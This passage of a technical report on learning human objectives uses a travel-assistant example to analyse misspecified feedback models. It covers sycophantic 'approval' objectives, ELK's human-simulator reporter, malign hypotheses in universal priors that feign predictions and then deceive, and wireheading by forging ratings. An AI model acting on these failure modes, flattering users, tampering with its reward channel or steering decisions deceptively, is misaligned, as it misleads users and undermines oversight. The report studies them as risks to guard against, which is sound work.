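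Preferring simple rewards does not restore the guarantee lost with a broad prior. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that uses any fixed rule, such as "take the shortest program", to choose one reward from those that fit the data. If two possible true rewards produce the same data but require different actions, the learner makes the same choice in both cases and is wrong in at least one. When they instead measure error as distance from the true reward, a good rule can at best halve the worst-case error, by choosing a reward in the middle of those that fit the data.

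These guarantees cover every possible person, but an assistant serves particular people. If simple rewards are more common among people, an assistant with a universal prior could choose well most of the time without any guarantee. A designer who uses a narrow class relies on a similar assumption about what people are like. When no booking can distinguish two candidates, as with a reward and its reversal, the assistant needs an assumption about the person to choose between them.

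## When the model of human feedback is wrong

A broader prior over objectives fixes a hypothesis class that is too small, but not a faulty model of human feedback. It can even worsen the effects of a faulty model, because a larger class contains objectives that reproduce the person's mistakes.

### Missing and superfluous features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, tested how a robot that takes orders behaves when its class of objectives is the wrong size. In their simulation, a person repeatedly orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has ten numerical features, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them. The robot has to infer the weights, which the person knows, from orders that contain the kind of mistakes Boltzmann rationality describes. After each order, the robot finds the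 weights that make all the orders so far most probable and takes the action those weights favour.

Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that obeys every order. When its model had the right features, the learning robot earned more because it learned to correct for the person's mistakes. With superfluous features, it still earned more, and its advantage still approached the largest possible. With missing features, it could earn less than the obedient robot. Compared with the correct model, missing features also made the learning robot disobey more often, while superfluous features made it more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are far better than too few.

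This kind of robot disobeys an order when no set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose the assistant scores trips on cheapness and comfort. A hired car scores −1 on both, a train 0 on both and a flight 1 on both. If the traveller orders the train, no weights explain her choice, because the flight scores highest when the two weights add up to more than zero, and the car scores highest when they add up to less. The assistant therefore treats her order as a mistake and books something else. If it also scored trips on low emissions, with 1 for the train and 0 for the others, a large enough weight on emissions would explain the order.

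Milli and colleagues also built a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If its list of features is adequate, it should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

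This is good evidence for breadth, but it concerns only the size of the class. The simulated person made exactly the kind of errors that the robot's model described, so only the list of features was wrong.

### The confident wrong answer

Suppose the assistant also answers the traveller's questions about trains and learns from her comparisons between pairs of answers. She wants accurate answers but can't check them, so when the wrong answer sounds confident and the right one sounds hesitant, she picks the wrong one. This happens in 20 per cent of comparisons, and in the others she picks the right one. The designers assumed that she errs at random 10 per cent of the time.

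The hypothesis class contains both "accuracy" and "what she approves" as objectives. Approval takes longer to describe, because the program has to include how she reacts to tone. If this adds 1,000 bits, about 20 words of plain text, the prior favours accuracy by 2^1,000 to one.

In 80 per cent of comparisons the two objectives favour the same answer, and the odds don't change. In the other 20 per cent, her choice has a probability of 0.9 under approval and 0.1 under accuracy, so it multiplies the odds in favour of approval by 9. On average, approval gains

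0.2 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.63 bits

per comparison, and its handicap is gone after about 1,600 comparisons. A hundred comparisons later, approval leads by about 10^19 to one. The assistant then has a reason to state a guess firmly when an accurate answer would admit doubt.

Designers who trust the traveller less can delay this result, but they can't prevent it.

| Assumed error rate | Gain for approval per comparison | Comparisons until the handicap is gone |
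|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.33 bits | 750 |
| 10% | 0.63 bits | 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.40 bits | 2,500 |
| 40% | 0.12 bits | 8,500 |

Approval wins even in the 20 per cent row, which assumes the correct overall error rate, because the model is wrong about which comparisons she gets wrong. If the assistant estimates the error rate itself, approval wins sooner. Accuracy then fits best with an error rate of 20 per cent and a loss of 0.72 bits per comparison, while approval fits with a rate near zero and almost no loss, so approval overcomes its handicap under the prior after about 1,400 comparisons. A tempered posterior, which gives each observation less than its full weight, delays approval's win in the same way as a pessimistic error rate.

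Truly random errors would not have this effect. If the traveller erred at random 10 per cent of the time, an objective that reproduced her errors would have to list them one by one, which takes at least 0.47 bits per comparison on average. An accurate objective fits her answers worse by the same amount, because it cannot predict when she will err, so listing the errors gives no advantage. Her bias towards confident answers does have the effect, because one rule of fixed length describes it however many comparisons she makes.

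A narrower class of objectives would have done better here. Suppose it contained only accuracy, brevity and politeness, and that brevity and politeness each matched her choices half the time. Each comparison would favor accuracy over either of them by about 0.95 bits on average, so accuracy would remain the most probable objective however many comparisons she made. The assistant could also notice that something was wrong, because over a thousand comparisons it would count about 200 errors where its model predicts about 100, far more than chance would explain. With approval in the class and the error rate left free, the assistant finds an objective that fits every choice, and the mismatch disappears. A check that looks for choices the model can't explain, like the one Milli and colleagues built, would find none.

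If the observation model is wrong, the posterior tends to settle on the KL-closest hypothesis, the member of the class that predicts the data best on average. Widening the class can only bring that hypothesis closer to the person's actual behaviour, including her mistakes. The narrow class succeeded because it happened to include accuracy. In the example of the emissions motive from the start of the report, the same narrowness caused failure, and a designer doesn't know in advance which situation she is in.

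### Reporters that simulate the judge

The traveller could look up the timetable before judging. If she checked it in more than half of the comparisons, accuracy would beat "what she approves without checking", because each checked comparison favours accuracy as strongly as each unchecked one favours approval. But a third objective, "what she would approve given what she has seen", fits both kinds of judgment. It takes some extra bits to describe, but once the evidence outweighs them, it beats both of the others.

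*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this rival in a system that answers questions. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the forecasts that look good. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the forecast video still looks fine. To forecast such a video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

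Two reporters do well in this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's own representation of the vault, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. They agree on every case that people label correctly. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator says it is gone and the human simulator says it is there. Christiano and colleagues point out that a single mistaken label makes training favor the human simulator, which copies the mistake. As in the earlier competition between accuracy and approval, each systematic labelling error strengthens that preference.

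Even with perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to reach in training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. The simulator's 1,000-bit handicap then becomes an advantage, and a prior that favours short programs picks the simulator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

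The most relevant experiment on language models is small. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) simulated a suggestible judge instead of using human raters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the judge was. The model accepted 47.4 per cent of wrong answers before training and 47.9 per cent after it, so it already had the habit of agreeing with users, and training on the flawed reward didn't remove it. That is unsurprising if the levels of suggestibility were evenly spread, since accepting a wrong answer would then earn 1 on average, the same as rejecting it.

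In another version, each training prompt included a label stating how suggestible the judge was. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label for a judge who was not suggestible at all, a level that never occurred in training. The model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from about 52 to 74 per cent. These figures are averages over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label in only six of them. In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers. Labels that named the slant raised its score for even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, still below the 82 per cent it scored before this training.

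Harris and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors and copied others. Harris and colleagues suggest that a trained model learns errors that follow a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, and leaves out those that would complicate its fit to the data. The arithmetic of the confident answer would separate the errors in the same way if neural networks favoured short descriptions.

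Another approach is to examine a model's internal activations instead of relying on its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses a small classifier, called a probe, to detect activation patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. A probe trained on human labels can still pick up the systematic errors in those labels.

### Which errors the inference tolerates

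*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors the standard observation models are robust to when the learner has unlimited data. The answer depends on what the designers need from the learned reward.

If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, and the designers need only that the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, the learner tolerates any errors as long as the traveller gives every option some chance and chooses the best options most often. She may err more on Mondays, or more on expensive trips. But if she reliably prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, she no longer chooses the best option most often, and the guarantee fails. If the designers need the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value for how noisy her choices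 are. A learner that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error.

Whether a wrong noise level matters depends on how the learner uses its prior. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong noise level never changes what their robot does, because it only multiplies all the inferred weights by the same number. It can change what a Bayesian robot does, because the assumed noise determines how much each observation counts against the prior. In the earlier example comparing actual emissions with the emissions figure on the booking screen, the true objective needed about 39 informative answers to overcome a 100-bit deficit. The true objective would need about 214 if the assistant assumed an error rate of 40 per cent when the real rate was 10 per cent.

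None of the standard models is robust to a wrong assumption about how the traveller discounts the future or what her actions lead to. In a 2024 sequel, Skalse and Abate measured how far the learned reward can be from the true one, on a scale where 1 means that the two rank policies in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance cannot be guaranteed to fall below 0.5. The earlier example of potential shaping suggests why. The bonus for entering the station and the penalty for leaving it cancel out at a discount of 10 per cent a step, but at 5 per cent they leave a net loss of 0.25. The bonus and penalty can be any size, and if both are a thousand times larger, the net loss is 250, which could outweigh everything else in the trip.

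They also show that the learner has no guarantee of a good result, however small the difference between the assumed and the actual behaviour. One traveller might like trains very slightly more than flights and take the train 50.1 per cent of the time, while another likes flights very slightly more and takes the train 49.9 per cent of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same but their rankings are opposite, so an error of 0.2 percentage points can reverse the ranking the learner infers. The scale doesn't measure how strongly people care, so this reversal counts as the worst possible error, although neither traveller would mind it much.

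Worst cases like these may be rare. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove a negative theorem but reach a more hopeful conclusion. When actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Whatever the data, there is a possible person for whom this happens and whose most likely actions are the ones observed. However, the proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner saw, and Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

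They then add an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, an action that has become less popular can't become popular again. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most

(2 / c) × (average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model)

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found the predicted pattern with simulated people who looked too little ahead or overestimated their control over random events. For a test with real people, they recorded ten players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the pad from their flights, and its estimate improved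 steadily as its model of the players improved.

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis uses a distance between rewards that can be small even when their rankings are opposite, that it assumes a single best-fitting reward, and that nobody knows whether log-concavity typically holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. For a broad prior, the most important difference from their experiments is the size of the class of objectives. In each experiment, the learner inferred one number, such as the position of the pad, and no objective in its class could express "crash where these players crash". The results show that better models of people help a learner with few candidate objectives. A learner that considers every computable objective is closer to the setting of Skalse and Abate, whose examples need rewards with large cancelling bonuses.

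A universal prior doesn't exclude those rewards, but it gives less weight to the ones that take longer to describe. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that if the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards with high probability, and the learner picks from that set whenever it can, a guarantee that holds within the set holds overall with the same probability. So a preference for simple objectives could restore some tolerance, provided people's objectives are simple in the designer's language. The preference doesn't protect the learner from approval, which takes only 1,000 extra bits to describe.

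*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows more clearly how large the loss from an ordinary bias is. It used simulated people with known rewards and known biases, because the true rewards of real people aren't available for comparison. The first test used 20 small random environments with ten states each and 64 possible rewards. A learner that wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the learner concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

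When the learner had the right model of the human, the human's biases often helped it infer her reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, identifying the true one takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever her reward, so her driving supplied less than a hundredth of a bit. A driver who planned three steps ahead supplied about one bit, because she left the road to overtake only when she cared a great deal about speed. The same behaviour can therefore mislead one learner and inform another, depending only on the observation model.

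### A broad prior over observation models

A defender of broad priors can reply that the prior should cover pairs of objective and planner, so that it includes the hypothesis that the traveller trusts confident answers. This improves the example, because the assistant is no longer limited to accuracy with random errors and approval with random errors. It can also consider that she wants accuracy but falls for confident answers, which predicts her choices as well as approval does.

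But the new pair has to describe how she reacts to tone, and that same description made approval 1,000 bits longer. The two pairs therefore have about the same length, with the description in the observation model of one and the objective of the other. The prior no longer favours accuracy by 2^1,000 to one, and the comparisons can't separate the pairs, which is the problem of degenerate decompositions again. Accuracy keeps a substantial probability instead of losing nearly all of it, so a cautious assistant has some reason to hedge. Designers who knew about her weakness and built it into the observation model would do far better, because accuracy would then explain every choice and the comparisons would never overcome approval's 1,000-bit handicap.

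Partial knowledge of human biases also helps considerably. Chan and colleagues found that a learner given the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In two tests, a learner did better even with the wrong formula for short-sightedness. This supports a prior over a list of known biases with unknown strengths, which is far narrower than a prior over all computable planners. Learning biases from scratch has gone less well. Chan and colleagues report that a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and his co-workers showed very limited gains over assuming Boltzmann rationality, which Shah's group attributed to the brittleness of their neural network.

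A list of known biases covers only the mistakes that psychologists have already described, so the assistant can still mistake a new kind of error for a preference. Designers can reduce that risk by collecting some comparisons in which the traveller checks the timetable first, and by assuming that these judgments show what she wants while her unchecked ones may not. The designers have to supply this assumption because both sets of judgments also fit the objective "what she would approve given what she has seen". The assistant can then learn from the checked cases how tone misleads her and correct for it in the others. For questions she can never check, the assistant has to assume that she errs in the same way as on the questions she can.

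## Reasoning agents inside the universal prior

The wrong objectives discussed so far, such as "what she approves of", are fixed rules. A universal prior also includes programs that simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds might have inhabitants who reason and have their own goals. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that such programs could hold most of the weight wherever someone uses the prior to make an important decision. The inhabitants would work out what the user of the prior is observing, predict it correctly for as long as that suited them, and then make a false prediction to influence the decision. Researchers call such a program a malign hypothesis.

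### Christiano's argument

A rich world can have a very short description. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. A rule of this type takes 18 bits to specify, one for each combination of current state and number of live neighbours, yet people have built working computers inside the Game of Life. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states could run worlds hospitable to life. A four-state machine with two symbols has eight instructions with 16 possibilities each, so it takes 32 bits to specify. Nobody has found life in such a machine. But a universal prior does not penalize programs for running longer, so a program can run until life appears, if it ever does, and fills most of its world.

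Some of the resulting civilisations would also have to want influence over other worlds. They might care about what happens there, and they could affect it through anyone who bases decisions on a universal prior. The motive can be rare, because a one-in-a-thousand probability that a civilisation acts on it adds only about ten bits to the description.

Every program also needs a rule that turns part of its world into a string of bits. The inhabitants can't see this rule, but once they understand their physics, they can list the simplest candidates, such as reading one special cell at regular intervals or recording the highest-energy events in the universe. They can then write the same message in the places that many of these rules would read.

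The inhabitants' message has to match the data that some user of the prior observes. Christiano imagines them studying other civilisations, perhaps by simulation, to find people who make important decisions with a prior that gives the inhabitants' own world a lot of weight. They pick one at random, favouring those with more important decisions, and write out the data that this person will see. When the decision comes, they change the rest of the message.

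### The cost of finding the sensor

The argument only requires the malign hypothesis to be shorter than the intended model, which simulates the real world and reads off the agent's sensor. The intended model must specify where that sensor is. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one litre of it takes about 278 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes another 58. A cleverer way to specify the location would be shorter, but a universal prior gives no extra weight to places where somebody is trying to make predictions, such as a camera connected to a computer.

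The inhabitants of the malign hypothesis avoid these extra bits because they copy only data that somebody uses for an important decision. If there are a trillion such data streams, picking one takes 40 bits. The table uses these figures, and its other figures are illustrative.

| Part of the description | Intended model | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of the world | 100 bits | 100 bits |
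| Where to read the output | 336 bits | 40 bits |
| Inhabitants who want to influence the prior | none | 20 bits |
| Which important data stream to copy | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 436 bits | 200 bits |

On these figures, the malign hypothesis starts with odds of about 10^71 to one in its favour. Observations don't change these odds until the malign hypothesis makes a false prediction.

In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Michael Cohen points out that a program could shorten its description by the same amount without any inhabitants. It would search simple worlds for data streams on which somebody bases an important decision, and output one of them. This program would never make a deliberately false prediction. It and the malign hypothesis both have to pick the agent's stream from the same list, so the description length of that choice cancels and only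 the rest of each description matters. Cohen gives his personal estimates, with ranges for how he thought they might change after another hour's work.

| Part of the description | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output when they act | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess an output rule that works | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data streams | 15 bits | 8–35 |
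| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Malign hypothesis in total | 96 bits | |
| Direct program without inhabitants | 30 bits | 18–100 |

Under these estimates, the direct program has a 66-bit advantage, or about 10^20 to one. Christiano replied that a malign program could also take a shortcut by scanning possible worlds for messages left on purpose, instead of describing how reasoners emerge and guess the output rule. He thought such messages would be easier to specify than important predictions. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits and made a very preliminary guess that the two kinds of scan are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He still thought only about one civilisation in a million would try to deceive a user of the prior, which Christiano found surprisingly low.

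The dispute therefore depends on whether a message left on purpose takes fewer bits to describe than a data stream that somebody is about to act on. Both sides rely on intuition here, and their estimates range too widely to determine which kind of program has more weight.

### What a malign hypothesis gains from human feedback

Christiano's argument is about predicting data, but it extends to systems that learn objectives. Suppose a successor to the travel assistant advises a national railway and learns from the managers' ratings of its proposals. A malign hypothesis predicts the ratings for timetables and ticket prices exactly as the intended model does, so it keeps its starting advantage through years of feedback. Then the railway asks for new control software, and the hypothesis predicts the highest rating for a design that would serve the agents inside it. If the assistant installs that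 design, a bad rating afterwards may come too late to prevent harm.

The bound on total prediction error doesn't prevent this. Each time the mixture gives a probability below one half to something the intended model predicted with certainty, the malign side loses at least one bit of its lead. A lead of 236 bits therefore allows at most about 236 such errors. Spread over a million ratings, they would hardly affect the average error, but even one might be enough for the inhabitants to achieve their aim.

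As with the dogmatic prior, the hypothesis loses no weight for false predictions about actions the assistant doesn't take, so it could predict terrible ratings for every safe design. But the dogmatic prior requires a peculiar reference machine, whereas these false predictions could arise with an ordinary one.

The risk also depends on which of the three versions of the prior the designers choose. A prior over joint programs for the world, the person and her objective is closest to Christiano's case, because the intended program has to locate the assistant's sensors in a simulated world. Under this prior, a malign program has to match everything the assistant observes as well as the ratings. Under a prior over predictors of feedback, a malign program has to match only the ratings, and its false prediction directly determines which action looks best.

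A prior over utility functions with a fixed observation model is less exposed to simulated reasoners in one way, since the designers supply the description of the world and no hypothesis has to specify where a sensor is in it. But a program can still simulate reasoners and let them choose the utility of each outcome. Such a program would be too long to compete with the 30-bit objective "comfortable, but avoid flying", but it might be shorter than an objective of 10,000 bits. It would also never need to make a false prediction, since it could value every trip the traveller has compared just as she does and still give the highest possible utility to an outcome she has never considered.

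### Can the inhabitants control the output?

Cohen's estimates give the most bits to guessing the output rule. He thinks this guess is hard because, in the version of the prior he considers, the instructions that write the output are independent of the instructions that run the world, and nothing in the world depends on what the program has written. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0, so inhabitants who want the next bit to be a 1 seem to have no way to make that happen.

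Christiano answers with an example about signals. Suppose the user has observed 0110, and the inhabitants want the user to expect a 1 next. They send flashes of two colours in the pattern 01101. A machine that reads the colours the other way round outputs 10010, and the user's data rule it out at the first bit. Any machine that reads the flashes and fits the data outputs 1 next. Because the inhabitants don't know which code the machine uses, their attempt gets half the weight, and Christiano notes that the same uncertainty halves the weight of the intended model.

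Cohen accepted that inhabitants who write out a string make it slightly more probable, but he expected the effect to be very small. Christiano thinks the effect must be larger than the weight of the intended model, because the data from a camera are an arbitrary arrangement of matter on an arbitrary planet. He challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading the camera so simple that Christiano could not find a simpler one for reading something a civilisation controls.

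The inhabitants also need time to work this out before the output starts, and a program that starts reading billions of years into its world's history has to specify when to start. The rule might instead wait for a pattern that never occurs naturally, so that the inhabitants could choose when the output starts. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth credits the timing problem to Abram Demski and doubts that simple fixes work. The more a program specifies about the intelligence it is waiting for, the less it gains by simulating a world in which intelligence evolves.

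### Can a program study an incomputable prior?

A critic argued in 2024 that the inhabitants can't study the prior's users in the way Christiano describes. A universal prior is incomputable, so no program can simulate a person who uses it exactly. At best the inhabitants can simulate people who use a practical approximation. Such approximations have to return answers in a reasonable time, so they favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. The inhabitants could therefore influence only the exact prior, whose users they can't simulate.

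The critic added that a world can't simulate itself as fast as it runs. If the inhabitants simulate a user whose prior includes their own world, the simulated copy of that world runs more slowly than the original and reaches the moment of output only after that moment has passed in the original.

Defenders of the argument replied that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how ministers will weigh the advice without simulating the government, and chess programs can choose good moves even if they assume that moves far ahead will be random. The critic answered that a small approximation sometimes changes the result completely, as when engineers ignore the thin layer of slowed air next to a wing and get the forces on it badly wrong. Here, each simulated user would have a cruder prior than the one before, and nobody had worked out what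 happens after many levels.

Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let programs reason consistently about programs like themselves, might avoid the difficulty. One participant in the debate thought the inhabitants' message would then become noise, because if the inhabitants act on the oracle's forecast of their own behaviour, the consistent solution may be to act at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible actions were consistent, the message would still carry 99 bits. They agreed that the question needed a formal model but didn't produce one, so the objection shows a gap in Christiano's argument without refuting it.

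### Is it sound reasoning about simulations?

A defender of universal priors might accept every step of the argument and deny that anything has gone wrong. If most copies of the assistant's experience occur in simulations, perhaps it should expect the simulators to intervene. Wyeth used to hold roughly this view. He thought that if a universal prior gives the possibility significant weight, people should take it seriously too, and then it isn't really an attack.

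David Matolcsi makes a related argument without starting from program lengths, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (2024). In his example, humanity asks an Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions whether to go to war with aliens or accept their territorial demands. Suppose the aliens could run 999 simulations of this moment, all of which end in disaster if humanity fights. An Oracle that gave equal weight to every copy of its situation would put the probability of disaster at 99.9 per cent or more, whatever would happen in the real war. The aliens would have determined the forecast even though the Oracle was honest. On this view, any good predictor that takes simulations seriously is vulnerable, including a universal prior.

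Wei Dai's version, which Wyeth quotes, explains how the simulations could outweigh the real world under a universal prior. Wyeth calls the world that uses the prior Predictoria and the world that runs the simulations Adversaria. Suppose both have the same laws of physics, and Adversaria builds a trillion full-scale replicas of Predictoria's planet. Specifying one replica takes about as many bits as specifying the real planet, because either way the program must specify starting conditions and a location. Each replica has about the same weight as the original, so together they outweigh it by a factor of about a trillion, or 40 bits. Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the description because it develops from the starting conditions.

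A hypothesis of this kind also has to specify when the simulators intervene. Wyeth argues that moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, so Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, though this could take many years. Dai suggests that the simulators could stop each replica soon after intervening and start another from an untouched copy, so the combined weight of the replicas would never fall.

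Wyeth partly changed his mind after other researchers at a conference persuaded him that a gap he already knew about in the universal prior could leave it open to attack. People know that anything that makes predictions about the universe is part of it, but a universal prior gives no extra weight to worlds in which something computes the prior. It treats observations from a sensor on a computer as no more likely than observations from inside a star. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers therefore gains weight by explaining why the observations come from such an unusual place. Much of that weight is undeserved, because the designers already knew that the sensor was on a computer.

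He compares the mistake to an argument for God's existence. Someone surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock might conclude that another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in them.

The flaw makes the malign argument possible, but Wyeth still thinks it depends on strong assumptions about Adversaria. Its physics must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and that life must care a great deal about other mathematical worlds and have enormous computing power. It might also have to coordinate with other civilisations that want different things. Predictoria must be computable, preferably simple, but still able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

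Some commenters on his post proposed a solution from decision theory, in which the agent refuses to act on threats from simulators. Others replied that a malign hypothesis doesn't appear to the agent as a threat it could refuse, because its world model predicts that most available actions will go very badly and it has no other model to use for its decisions.

### Does it matter for systems people could build?

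LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts. One, by Charlie Steiner in 2022, is titled *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* There are good reasons not to worry much about the problem, since no one can run the exact prior, and the simplest worlds with life would take far too long to simulate.

A reviewer of the argument disagreed, and thought that an agent needs only three properties to be vulnerable: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses written in terms of its own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate what kinds of civilisation simple worlds produce. Such an agent can be persuaded by abstract reasoning about what those civilisations would do, without simulating any of them. None of these properties is unique to universal priors, though today's systems may lack all three in the relevant form.

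### Charging for running time

The most direct remedy is to penalise slow programs. A speed prior adds roughly the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one more bit. A program that simulates a world for 10^120 steps would receive a penalty of about 399 bits. But the intended model also simulates a universe, so its penalty would be similar. Both would end up with less weight than faster programs that predict ratings from statistical regularities.

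Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a stricter version called cut-off induction, which gives equal weight to every program up to some length N and ignores any program that runs for more than T steps. One commenter argued that it is computable and keeps a limited form of the main guarantee. The predictor makes at most about K bits' worth of extra errors compared with any program within the limits, where K is that program's complexity.

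Another commenter objected that a time limit would usually exclude the real universe as well, because simulating it is so inefficient. The predictor would then do well only by finding a more efficient program, which might be a reasoner with goals. That program could wait years for the right moment without violating the error bound, just as a malign hypothesis could in the exact prior. The commenter offered to pay up to about $400 for a post explaining why such bounds exclude these programs, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have a proof.

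Speed priors therefore penalize hypotheses that reach reasoners by simulating a universe's history, but they don't remove reasoners from the hypothesis class. They also weaken the predictor's error bound and give less weight to objectives that take a long time to evaluate, even if one of them is the true objective. They could worsen the problem of reporters that simulate a human judge, because the simulator may run faster than an honest translation.

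### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

In 2021 Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed an agent that allows for malign hypotheses and limits the damage they can do. It learns to imitate a human demonstrator, and its hypotheses are policies the demonstrator might be following. At each step it keeps a set of leading policies, roughly those with posterior weight above a threshold α. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability any policy in the set assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to act.

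Suppose the demonstrator has a 97 per cent chance of rejecting the new control software and a 3 per cent chance of installing it. A malign policy that has matched her perfectly so far gives 2 per cent to rejecting it and 98 per cent to installing it. The agent takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, 2 per cent for rejecting and 3 per cent for installing, and asks her the remaining 95 per cent of the time. On ordinary days the two policies agree, and the agent acts without asking.

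As long as the true policy stays in the set, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. If it asks with probability θ, the total probability of an action, including the times she takes it herself, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she always acted. Over a run in which the values of θ add up to 3, no event becomes more than e^3, or about 20, times as likely. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have at most about a 20-in-a-million chance under the agent.

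The threshold has to be low enough to keep the true policy in the set. If that policy takes 30 bits to describe, a threshold of 2^(−40) keeps it there with probability at least 99.9 per cent, by the same argument that protects a true objective from elimination. Cohen and his co-authors prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so the agent asks less and less often, though the number of questions may still grow without limit. If θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

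Their bound on the sum is proportional to 1/α³ and to one over the prior weight of the true policy, so it is enormous in practice. For the 30-bit policy and a threshold of 2^(−40), it is above 10^45.

A proof with better constants might help, but the malign hypotheses themselves make some of the questions necessary. Suppose that together they lead the true policy by 20 bits. They could then be a million separate policies, each with the same weight as the true one and each deviating from it at a different time. Any threshold that keeps the true policy in the set also keeps the others, so the agent may need a million questions to eliminate them. An agent using an ordinary Bayesian mixture would ask no questions and make at most about 20 serious errors, but any of those could be a catastrophe. If the malign hypotheses lead by 236 bits, as in the illustrative table, the worst case rises to about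 10^71 questions. Conservative imitation is therefore practical only if the malign hypotheses have a small lead or tend to deviate at the same time.

The agent also gives up learning an objective. It copies the demonstrator's mistakes, including a preference for answers that sound confident, and it can't plan a better railway than she would.

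## Learning objectives through a reward channel that can be corrupted

An agent that keeps learning an objective, instead of copying a demonstrator, can interfere with the evidence it learns from. Suppose the travel assistant learns from star ratings that the traveller enters in a booking app it has permission to edit. It could change every rating to five stars. The path from her judgement to the assistant's records is its reward channel, and researchers call an agent's deliberate tampering with this channel wireheading. An agent built to maximise ratings has an obvious motive to tamper. The usual planning rule for value learners gives the same motive to an agent that uses ratings only as evidence about her objective, even though a forged rating reveals nothing about what she wants.

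### How the evidence becomes a target

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that learns a utility function from its reward. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A person with the true utility function u* judges the state to be worth u*(s). The state includes the condition of the agent's sensor, so the reward r the agent receives can differ from u*(s).

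The agent has two sets of beliefs. B describes the world, where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r there. C describes the objective. It starts as a prior C(u) over a class of utility functions, and it assumes that a person with utility function u gives state s the reward u(s). After receiving r in state s, the agent therefore drops every utility function that gives s a different value and rescales the rest. Like Dewey's value learner, it scores each outcome with the beliefs it would hold afterwards:

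V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states, rewards and utility functions.

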